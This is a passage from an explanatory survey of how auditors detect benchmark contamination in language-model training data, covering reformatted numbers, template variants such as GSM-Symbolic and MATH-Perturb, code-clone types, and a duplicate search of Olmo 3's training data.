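A company can also change or withdraw a model that it hosts, and then nobody can rerun the audit. Judges with public weights avoid this problem. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on their judge's labels, so the models learn that judge's definition of a duplicate along with its mistakes. On held-out pairs, about 97% of the models' duplicate flags matched those labels, and the models found 84% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP. The researchers suggest filtering training data with a small model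 of this kind instead of a similarity threshold. However, a quarter of the held-out pairs were duplicates. If only 4 in 10,000 texts were duplicates and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% of the model's flags would be right, so an embedding search would still need to select candidates first.

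## Numbers in another format and problems with new numbers

Suppose an auditor finds two more versions of the ducks question in the training data. One has the same numbers in a different format, with "sixteen" eggs, digits for the three and the four, and a price of $2.00, so its answer is still $18. The other keeps the wording but has new numbers, with 20 eggs, five eaten, six baked and a price of $3, so its answer is $27.

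Comparing strings doesn't show which version is closer to the original, because both change the same four words. In both, the longest unchanged run is 17 words, 19 of the 45 eight-word runs survive (42%), and no 20-word run does. A rule that requires one matching 13-word run flags both versions, but rules that require over 70% of the 8-word runs or over 40% of the 20-word runs to match flag neither.

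An auditor should treat a problem with reformatted numbers differently from one with new numbers. If only the format of the numbers changes, the question and answer stay the same, so the problem is a paraphrase of the test item and should count as seen. A problem with new numbers is a template variant, which means it differs from the test item only in its numbers or names, and people disagree about whether that counts as seen.

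### One value in many forms

Many developers delete punctuation before they compare texts. This helps with some number formats and does damage to others.

| Written form | After deleting punctuation | What would restore the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1000 | Nothing more |
| 1 000 | 1 000 (two words) | Joining groups of three digits |
| 1e3 | 1e3 | Writing the number out in full |
| 10^3 | 103 | Working out the power first |
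| one thousand | one thousand (two words) | Converting number words to digits |
| 0.5 | 05 | Keeping decimal points |
| 1/2 | 12 | Working out the fraction first |
| `\frac{1}{2}` (LaTeX, a typesetting language) | frac12 | Converting the command, then working out the fraction |

Deleting symbols can also create false matches, as it can in program code. For example, 10^3 becomes 103 and 1/2 becomes 12, which could match a different problem that contains 103 or 12. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that models have fixed vocabularies and split large numbers into tokens unpredictably. This complicates rules that count tokens, because two spellings of one number may differ in length as well as content.

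A better program would convert every number to a standard form before changing the punctuation, but each conversion introduces its own errors. Joining groups of three digits can also join separate numbers in a list, and converting "one" to 1 changes "no one". In German, 1.000 means a thousand, so the program has to identify the language of the text. If a test item asks for 1e3 written out in full, converting it to 1000 puts the answer in the question.

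Programs that grade answers can already match many numbers written in different formats. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) graded models with a checker that normalizes an answer's text, then uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference. Checking an answer is easier than cleaning training data because an answer is a single expression. In running text, the program first has to find where each expression begins and ends.

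### OpenAI's search for GPT-3's sums

An early contamination check shows how much the result depends on which written forms an auditor searches for. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on random arithmetic problems such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 2,000 problems of each type. For three-digit problems, both numbers were drawn from 0 to 999. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of these additions and 94.2% of these subtractions right.

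To see whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, OpenAI searched the training data for each three-digit problem in two forms, "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456". It found 17 of the 2,000 additions (0.8%) and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions (0.1%). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, concludes that memorization could explain only a trivial fraction of the correct answers. It adds that many wrong answers came from mistakes such as a forgotten carry, which suggests the model was calculating.

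The search would have missed many ways to write a sum, such as "123+456" without spaces, "the sum of 123 and 456", "add 123 to 456", the same numbers in reverse order, or a column of figures in a table. It would also have missed a receipt that lists $123 and $456 above a total of $579.

These omissions probably don't change the conclusion. There are a million possible additions of this kind, counting each order separately. At a rate of 17 in 2,000, about 8,500 of them would occur in the data in the two forms. For memory to explain GPT-3's accuracy, the data would have to contain about 800,000, or 94 times as many. Including problems that occur in reverse order could at most double the count, and the other forms seem unlikely to supply the rest.

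The argument is much weaker for two-digit sums, which OpenAI didn't search for. GPT-3 got 100% of them right, but there are only 10,000, so a large web corpus could contain most of them. The forgotten carries are also limited evidence, since they show only how the model reached some of its wrong answers.

GPT-3 seemed to have memorized some famous sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that it correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. It gave the same answer when the last digit of the second number was dropped, making it 8765432, although the correct sum was then 21111110.

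### Common numbers and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, argue that a search for whole sums is too narrow. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with public training data, and counted how often each number occurs in that data. They then compared the model's accuracy on problems with common and rare numbers:

Δ = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

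For multiplication with two examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of the problems right overall, but Δ was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right and Δ was 16.8 points. The model did over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23.

Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not cause the whole gap. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. The gap also disappeared on an easy task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, the model was almost perfect and Δ was zero.

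The frequency of a number can't serve as a matching rule. Even the rarer numbers in the study occur millions of times in the data, so every item would count as seen. But Razeghi and colleagues also counted how often the first number occurs within a few words of the correct answer, such as 23 near 414 for 23 × 18. By that measure, Δ for multiplication rose to 89.9 points. This count includes many of the written forms that OpenAI left out, because any words or symbols can come between the numbers. It covers only digits, so it still misses "twenty-three", and it also includes numbers that appear near each other by chance.

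It's less clear how well arithmetic learned in one format transfers to another. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), small models trained on one way of writing out sums and then on another often did worse than models trained from scratch on the second. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had not learned one general rule for adding numbers of different lengths.

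Recent models seem more flexible. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 436 textbook problems to solve once in prose and once by writing a program. For models that can program, the two scores differed by no more than about 3 points. These experiments all compare ways of doing a calculation. They don't test whether training on a problem written with 1,000 helps with the same problem written with 1e3, though it would be surprising if it didn't help a current model.

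### Emil and Diane

Yang and colleagues found a template variant within GSM8K. In a test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half as old as Alex and twice as old as Allison. Both questions ask for the other two people's combined age now.

| Step | Emil (test) | Diane (training) |
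|---|---|---|
| Years until the birthday | 24 − 19 = 5 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| Older person's age then | 2 × 24 = 48 | 2 × 30 = 60 |
| Younger person's age then | 24 ÷ 2 = 12 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 |
| Their ages now | 43 and 7 | 46 and 1 |
| Sum | 50 | 47 |

If a is the person's age now and b is the age at the later birthday, both problems have the same solution:

sum = 2b + b/2 − 2(b − a) = 2a + b/2

Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on such pairs tend to memorize the solution and may do poorly on problems that don't fit the pattern. They don't test this, and they leave open whether the pair counts as contamination.

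String matching works badly on this pair. The longest run of words the two questions share is the eight-word phrase "What is the sum of the ages of". An 8-word rule flags the pair because of this phrase, which many age problems could contain, and a 10-word rule doesn't flag it. An auditor could replace every number with the same placeholder before matching, which would make the ducks question with 20 eggs identical to the original. That wouldn't be enough for the Emil and Diane pair, because the names, family relationships and sentence order also differ.

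Changing the numbers can make a problem invalid. In the age problem, b must be even for the ages to be whole numbers, and it must be less than 2a for the younger person to have been born. A new number can also require a different method. A solver can find the last digit of 7^3 by multiplying it out (343), but finding the last digit of 7^2026 requires noticing that the last digits repeat in a cycle of four, so knowing how to solve the first question isn't enough to solve the second.

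Some problems have no usable template. *VAR-MATH* (2025) tried to turn 100 problems from three American mathematics competitions into templates and succeeded with 86. Tests built from templates may therefore leave out the problems that depend most on a particular number.

### GSM-Symbolic

If a model has memorized the answers to a benchmark, it should do worse when the numbers change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models this way in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from the GSM8K test set, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and set a range and conditions for each variable, for example so that a division comes out even. They then generated 50 versions of each question.

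| Model | Score on the 100 originals | Average score on the new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% |

Some other figures in the published results look like copying errors. For instance, the basic and chat versions of Gemma 7B score 50% and 33% on the originals, but both score exactly 25.6% on the new ones, so the basic version's apparent 24-point drop is hard to trust.

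Changing only the names made little difference to the average, while changing the numbers lowered it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also argue that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, and part of their evidence is how much scores vary between versions. For Phi-3.5 mini, the best and worst of the 50 sets were about 15 points apart.

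That much variation is normal for sets of 100 questions. If a model gets each question right with probability p, its score on n questions varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.821 and n = 100, this is 3.8 points. The actual figure for Phi-3.5 mini was 3.4. Any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a person who understands the mathematics, will show similar variation.

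The score on the 100 originals is just as uncertain, but Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats that score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, uses a recent paper to argue for more careful statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the drops they report are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

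### Larger numbers as a cause of the drop

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Their analysis allows for the fact that some templates are harder than others:

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β₁ · variant + β₂ · γ + (difficulty of the template)

Here "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The term γ measures how large the numbers are by adding the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written in digits. For the ducks question, these are 16 and 2, so γ is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. With 160 eggs and a price of $20, it would be 3.5. The "three" and "four" don't count because they are written as words.

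Without γ in the formula, the new versions made a significant difference for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the effect was significant for only four models.

The remaining drops had various likely causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that it had trouble with calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. But both drops disappeared when the researchers changed the style of the examples in the prompt, so sensitivity to format could also be responsible.

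A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because an experiment with only 100 originals could easily miss a difference of a few points. Długosz and colleagues show that GSM-Symbolic is weak evidence of widespread memorization, but they don't show that the models had no advantage on the originals. The models all have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

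### Comparing training questions with test questions

*MATH-Perturb* has a better way to separate memory from difficulty. Huang and colleagues started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, 164 from its official training set and 115 from its test set. Mathematics experts made two changed versions of each problem. The original method still works on the simple version, which usually has new numbers, but an equally small edit makes that method fail on the hard version.

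If new numbers only make problems harder, scores should fall by similar amounts on both parts. If models have memorized the originals, scores should fall more on the training part, which developers may use freely. The table shows the change in score from the original to the simple version.

| Model | Problems from the training part | Problems from the test part |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | −25.0 points | +2.6 |
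| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.8 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | −4.9 | +3.5 |
| o1-mini | −0.6 | +2.6 |

Scores fell on the training part for 14 of the 18 models and on the test part for only 7. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, but MetaMath's drop on the training part is not. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems and 7.3% of their simple variants. On the test part, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. It had apparently learned the answers to many training problems without learning how to solve them with other numbers.

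All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, mostly by 10 to 25 points, partly because those problems are harder. Some models also used the old method where it no longer applied. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they were sitting next to each other is 1/12. The hard version adds a speaking order and requires each speaker to sit next to the following one, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in about a third of those it treated the problem as the original.

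An embedding search wouldn't help an auditor tell the simple variants from the hard ones. When Huang and colleagues used one to find the closest match to each changed problem among the 279 originals, the right original nearly always came first for both kinds.

### Results on 2026 models

Newer models show little or no drop when the numbers change. Ran and colleagues made five variants with new numbers for each of the 346 textbook problems that allowed it. They tested 16 configurations of nine general models, including GPT-5.5, and none did significantly worse on the variants after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers say this limits how large any advantage from familiarity could be but doesn't prove that there is none.

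The models answered by writing programs, so larger numbers couldn't cause arithmetic mistakes. That removes the main problem with GSM-Symbolic, but it also makes the test easier for a model that remembers a textbook's method, because new numbers add no difficulty once it has written the right formula.

A LessWrong post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), reran part of the 2024 study with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It mainly tests another of the study's findings, that irrelevant details confuse models. After the post excluded details that a reasonable reader might have thought relevant, the remaining ones lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero. However, the post compares questions with and without irrelevant details, not original questions with their variants, so it can't show whether the models remember GSM8K's answers.

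If a model's score doesn't drop when the numbers change, its training data may still have been contaminated. A strong model can solve most GSM8K problems anyway, so memorized answers add little to its score. And a model that trained on many versions of the ducks question would do well on the original and on every new version. Changing the numbers can reveal memorized answers, but to detect exposure to template variants, an auditor needs the training data or questions written from scratch, like those in GSM1k, which follow the style of GSM8K.

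### Whether a template variant counts as seen

The best reason to count template variants as already seen is that someone who has solved Diane's problem only has to put Emil's numbers into the same steps. If GSM8K is supposed to test whether a model can work out which steps a new problem needs, Emil's problem doesn't test that for a model that has trained on Diane's.

Researchers also treat variants as one problem when they calculate error margins. The LessWrong post used ten versions of each of 100 templates, but calculated its margins with the templates, not the 1,000 questions, as the independent units. Długosz and colleagues do the same with their 5,000 questions. If a second version of the ducks question adds little evidence about what a model can do, then a model trained on one version has already seen much of what the other tests.

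However, a variant has a different answer, so a model can't solve it by repeating what it saw. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as almost exact recall that typically survives only small changes in wording. By that definition, a model that solves Emil's problem after training on Diane's has gone beyond memorization by applying a method to new numbers, which is the purpose of practice problems. GSM8K includes an official training set for this use, and a rule that counts Diane's problem as a leak would make that set a source of contamination.

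Such a rule would also flag too many test items, for the same reason that a textbook lesson can't count. Multiplying a price by a quantity is so common in school problems that almost no simple test item would be clean.

These arguments are stronger for some templates than for others. Multiplying a price by a quantity is a general skill, while the formula 2a + b/2 has little use outside Emil's problem. The variant's origin also matters. If a developer generates new versions of test questions and trains on them, those versions should count as contamination because they wouldn't exist without the test. Variants from an official training set or an ordinary textbook are better reported separately, as Nvidia does with its label for method leakage.

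## The same underlying computation

The ducks problem and the potter problem have different stories, but anyone who can solve one can solve the other. To count such a pair as a match, an auditor has to say what the problems share, which could be the function they compute, the algorithm that solves them or the key insight behind the solution.

Two programs compute the same function if they return the same output for every input. They use the same algorithm if they also produce that output in the same way. Quicksort and mergesort, two standard ways of sorting a list, compute the same function with different algorithms. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) arranges programs, algorithms and functions in levels, with many programs for each algorithm and many algorithms for each function. The insight behind a solution doesn't fit into these levels, because problems that require computing different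 functions can depend on the same idea.

### The same function

A word problem with fixed numbers has no input, so only its answer can be compared, and a shared answer is too broad a test. Replacing the numbers with variables gives a more useful function, (n − a − b) × p, which also fits the potter problem. But the auditor has to choose which numbers to replace. If only the price varies, the function is 9p, which matches any problem about selling nine things.

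No checker can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a program Q that first runs P and then sorts whatever list the user supplied. Q sorts lists if P eventually stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. The checker could then determine whether P stops by comparing Q with an ordinary sorting program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of the function a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

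The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that works on most of the short programs in a benchmark. Running two programs on the same inputs can prove that they differ, but it can prove that they are the same only if there are few enough inputs to try them all. A computer could quickly compare two programs on all 4,094 binary strings of up to 11 characters, but there are over 10^60 binary strings of 200 characters.

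### The same algorithm

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no such definition exists. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other divides the larger by the smaller and takes the remainder. For 21 and 6, they work as follows.

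- **Subtraction:** (21, 6) → (15, 6) → (9, 6) → (3, 6) → (3, 3), so the answer is 3.
- **Division:** 21 divided by 6 leaves 3, and 6 divided by 3 leaves 0, so the answer is 3.

Euclid described his algorithm using subtraction, but people who explain "Euclid's algorithm" today usually use division, so they seem to regard the two versions as the same. Yet the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who hasn't learned division can do it. Whether the versions are the same also depends on the level of description. On a very simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, both can become the same program.

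Sorting exam papers is another example. The sorter divides the pile into stacks of s papers, sorts each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merges the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if s is 1 and insertion sort, a different algorithm, if s is the whole pile. With 64 papers, doubling s six times turns mergesort into insertion sort, though few people would say that any single doubling changes the algorithm. Being the same algorithm is therefore not a transitive relation, just as a chain of small rewordings can end in a different question.

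Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose. Someone programming a small device may care about memory use, while a mathematician may care only about the idea. Yanofsky proposed a formal definition for a limited class of programs in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, but also calls the choice "really a subjective decision".

How a benchmark grades answers partly determines which differences between computations matter. A slow program can pass a test that only checks outputs on short inputs. CodeForces problems have time limits, so the algorithm matters more. A string of 200,000 characters has about 20 billion substrings, so a program that checks them all will run out of time, while one that reads the string once will not.

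### The same insight

Insight is even harder to define. Programs form a definite set of things to compare, but for ideas, Blass and colleagues can suggest only something like the set of all English texts.

One CodeForces problem asks for the fewest colors needed to color the numbers from 1 to n so that any two numbers whose XOR is prime have different colors. (XOR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ.) A text in Olmo 3's training data contains the same task for the numbers from 1 to 54, except that two numbers must have different colors if their difference is prime.

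Coloring each number by its remainder after division by 4 solves both problems. If two numbers have the same remainder, their difference and their XOR are both divisible by 4, so neither is prime. With color 0 changed to 4, the list of colors in the training text would also be a correct answer to the test problem for n = 54.

Spiesberger and colleagues' model judge labeled this pair "related", which doesn't count as a duplicate. Neither problem is a special case of the other, so the label is defensible. But the judge's instructions also define a pair as "equivalent" if the problems have different framings and an "identical algorithmic core", and that label would have made this pair a duplicate.

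### Four types of code clone

Software engineers call similar programs code clones and classify them on a more practical scale. The definitions below follow *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026). The examples are variants of a program that sums a list: `total = 0`, then `for x in nums: total += x`.

| Type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | The same two lines with a comment |
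| 2 | Also names, data types and fixed values | `s = 0`, then `for v in prices: s += v` |
| 3 | Also some statements | The same loop with an extra line that prints each number |
| 4 | The whole structure, if the program does the same thing | `total = sum(nums)` |

Researchers also use this scale for code in language models' training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) treats a Type 1 match between a model's output and its training data as recitation and a Type 2 match as adaptation to the user's context. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) uses Types 1 to 3 to test methods for detecting a code model's training data.

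Types 1 to 3 describe a program's text, while Type 4 describes its function, so a lower type doesn't guarantee the same function. If the Type 2 example started with `s = 1`, it would still be a Type 2 clone, but every total would be wrong by one.

*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) points out that there is no formal or precise definition of a clone. Because the border between Types 3 and 4 is unclear, some researchers sort such pairs by similarity instead. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) lists similarity bands in which all pairs below 50% form one group, "Weakly Type-3/Type-4". It also sets a minimum clone size of six lines or 50 tokens. Some MBPP solutions are much shorter, including one that only returns N − 1.

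### The maximum-subarray problem in disguise

The task in MBPP's item 125 is to find the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its match in Olmo 3's training data is the maximum-subarray problem, where the task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second.

The training text solves the problem with Kadane's algorithm. It reads the list once and keeps track of the best sum among runs that end at the current number. That run either starts at the current number, v_i, or extends the best run that ended just before it:

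best_i = max(v_i, best_(i−1) + v_i)

The answer is the largest of these values. MBPP's reference program works almost the same way but resets its running total to 0 whenever the total becomes negative. The two programs proceed as follows for the string 11000010001.

| Character | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
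| Total in MBPP's program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Total in the training program | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The largest total is 6, from the substring 00001000, which has seven 0s and one 1.

These programs don't compute the same function, since one takes a string and the other a list. Even after the string is converted to a list, they disagree on strings without a 0. For 111, MBPP's program returns 0 and the training program returns −1. Most programmers would probably still say they use the same algorithm. The training text contains only part of the insight, because it leaves out the conversion.

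On the clone scale, the pair is closer to Type 3, because the programs have similar loops. They do different things, which rules out Type 4. The pair would fail a rule that required the same function but pass one that allowed a change of input.

### Splitting database questions by query

Researchers grouped test items by computation before large language models became common. One early case is text-to-SQL, the task of translating English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" need the same query with a different course filled in. The usual way of splitting a dataset could put one question in the training set and the other in the test set.

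In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting the data by query instead. They replaced names and values with variables, treated queries that became identical as one, and kept all the questions for each query in the same part of the split. Their dataset, Advising, has 4,570 questions from students about courses but only 211 distinct queries.

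They also built a simple system that picks a query template from the training part and fills in the blanks. It can't write a new query, so it must score zero on the query split. The table compares its accuracy with that of a neural network that can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Template system, split by question | Template system, split by query | Neural network, split by question | Neural network, split by query |
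|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57% | 0% | 71% | 20% |
| Scholar (publications) | 52% | 0% | 59% | 5% |

On Advising, a system that could only reuse old queries beat the neural network, so the old split was a poor test of whether a system could write a new query. The network's drop in accuracy isn't all due to lost memorization, since writing a new query is harder than choosing a known one. But on the Academic dataset, where few questions share a query, its accuracy fell only from 81% to 74%.

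The number of matches depends on how much the researcher replaces with variables. WikiSQL, a large dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, has 77,840 distinct queries for 80,654 questions. If table and column names also become variables, only 488 patterns remain, and one of them covers more than half the queries. A later split, in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025), replaces these names. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes another split, which keeps the test databases out of training.

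Whether two questions count as the same computation also depends on the language used to express it. In GeoQuery, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different queries in another formal notation. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting results on both splits, because a split by question measures whether a system can cope with different ways of asking.

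### Matching programs by structure

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two open training sets for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval. They first compared characters, using the number of single-character edits needed to turn one program into another. For each solution, they kept the 500 closest programs and compared their syntax trees. A syntax tree represents a program's structure, so changes to names and spacing don't affect the comparison. The final score, from 0 to 100, was the higher of the two:

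S(p, p*) = max(S_surface(p, p*), S_semantic(p, p*))

Comparing training programs with the reference solution by characters and by structure catches different copies. One training program was the reference solution with most of its lines commented out. It scored 91 on characters but 0 on structure. Another used different names and scored 79 on characters and 93 on structure.

A problem counted as seen if it scored 100. In The Stack, 20.8% of the 500 MBPP problems tested and 18.9% of the HumanEval problems met this threshold, although the dataset's developers had already removed string matches with both benchmarks. In the Pile, a more general collection, the figures were 3.6% and 12.2%.

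Despite the label "semantic", this method mostly finds Type 2 clones. It gave a match score of 100 to two programs, although one counts numbers that are zero or below and the other counts numbers that are zero or above. It also misses correct solutions with a different structure, so Riddell and colleagues describe their figures as minimums.

A model can't always use a solution that appears in its training data. One MBPP problem is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. Programs similar to the solution appeared at least ten times in the training data of the code model StarCoderBase, but the model wrote a program that adds every whole number below n. For n = 6, the correct answer is 12, but this program returns 15. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the hard part was understanding the problem description. Searching only for solutions can't show whether the training data also contained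 a description that would have helped.

### What the search of Olmo 3 found

Spiesberger and colleagues use a functional definition, under which a training text duplicates a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item, so they don't have to define "the same algorithm". They found duplicates for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems and every MBPP problem. For about 90% of the MBPP problems, the single most similar training text was a duplicate.

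The rule doesn't flag everything. For MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries, the most similar training texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40, and the researchers found no duplicates among them.

None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed pairs. To see what kinds of pairs these were, they had a model sort all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs into seven groups.

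| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, solved by the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

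N-gram filters will probably miss the last group, because there is no reason to expect the problem statements to share long runs of words. The filters also missed most of the easier cases. Even if every CodeForces pair they removed was an almost word-for-word copy, they caught fewer than half of all such copies.

The size of the last group is uncertain because the model had to assign every pair to one of the seven groups and could not reject any as a false match. A pair that the earlier judges had wrongly accepted would most likely end up in "different problem, same algorithm".

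The table also counts pairs instead of test items. The top four rows cover the paraphrases and translations, which make up 27.1% of the CodeForces pairs, or about 312. A rule that accepted only those would flag at most 312 of the 468 problems (67%), and fewer if some problems had several such matches.

One of the published CodeForces examples shows how much "enough to solve" can cover. The test problem is to count certain pairs of positions in a list that contains each number from 1 to n once. The training problem allows any list of positive integers, so the judge called the test problem a special case. But the test problem allows lists of up to 500,000 numbers and the training problem only 100,000, so a program fast enough for the training problem might be too slow for the test problem.

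In the other example, two players take turns eating cakes, and the task is to find how many the first player, Alice, will eat. The training text restates the problem accurately, but its program is wrong. For a single cake it returns 0, although Alice would eat that cake. The pair still counts because the definition is about learning to solve the problem, even though a model that learned to imitate the text would learn a program that fails.

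### Does this rule count all learning?

A critic could argue that the functional definition turns everything a model learns into contamination:

1. A test item counts as seen if learning to solve some training text is enough to solve it.
2. A model solves a test item by using knowledge and methods that it learned in training.
3. It learned them from training texts.
4. So for every item that the model solves, its training texts were enough to solve it.
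5. So every item that the model solves counts as seen.

If this were right, the clean subset would contain only items the model gets wrong, and no score could show that the model can handle new problems.

The argument fails because a model may need several texts together to solve a test item. It could combine an idea from one text with a technique from another, and neither text would be a duplicate by itself. In the database example, a system that has learned to find Professor Smith's courses and to find Friday courses still has to combine the two queries to find Smith's Friday courses. The search of Olmo 3 also found no duplicate for about a quarter of the CodeForces problems.

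However, the definition has a gap. No text x is enough by itself to solve an item, because the solver also needs to read English and write Python. So the definition has to assume some background knowledge, B. If B includes everything else the model learned, then even a gardening article counts as "enough" for any item that B already covers. The obvious fix is to require that B and x together are enough to solve the item and that B alone is not.

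That repair has the same weakness as measuring a text's effect by leaving it out of training. If the text has equivalents elsewhere in the data, they stay in B, so none of them would count. An auditor would first have to decide which texts to treat as equivalent.

A better reply is to count only training texts specific to the test item. A lesson on subtraction helps with thousands of problems, so it wouldn't count, while a solution to the puzzle about Emil's family would. This rule handles the extremes well but not the maximum-subarray problem, whose solution is also useful elsewhere. For example, the largest profit from buying a stock once and selling it later is the largest sum of consecutive daily price changes. The rule also works badly for MBPP, because its items are common exercises, such as flattening a nested list.

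Another possibility is to count the steps that remain after solving the training problem. The list-flattening match leaves none. For an MBPP item that asks whether two lists have an element in common, a training text shows how to list the common elements, so the solver only has to check whether that list is empty. For item 125, a solver who has the training program, `max_subarray_sum`, needs one more line:

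`max(0, max_subarray_sum([1 if c == "0" else -1 for c in s]))`

This line is short, but most of the difficulty is in thinking of it. The number of steps also depends on what counts as a step. In Euclid's algorithm, for example, one division can replace several subtractions.

An auditor could instead take a model that fails the test item, show it the training problem with its solution, and see whether it then succeeds. This directly measures how hard it is to get from the training problem to the test item. The result applies only to that model, because a weaker one might miss the connection and a stronger one might not need the hint.

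The most useful way to decide whether a shared computation counts is to consider what the score is supposed to show. If MBPP is meant to show that a model can write routine Python functions, training on routine functions is ordinary practice. If CodeForces is meant to show that a model can devise an algorithm for an unfamiliar problem, a training problem with the same algorithm undermines the result, even if the stories are completely different. This approach works only if the developer states the claim before the audit, because otherwise they can switch to a weaker claim whenever matches turn up.

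Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a related objection, that developers may only want to cover every common task in training, so it doesn't matter whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones. They accept that this goal is legitimate but say that developers who adopt it should say so. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between familiar examples, however well a model does it, is as useful in practice as handling unfamiliar problems.

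## How much each kind of exposure raises scores

Another way to decide which matches count is to train a model on them and see whether its score rises. If training on some kind of match doesn't raise the score, there is little reason to flag it.

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks into random halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half. They tested the model on the original items in that half (the seen items) and in the other half (the unseen items), and on a related control benchmark that they hadn't duplicated in the fine-tuning data.

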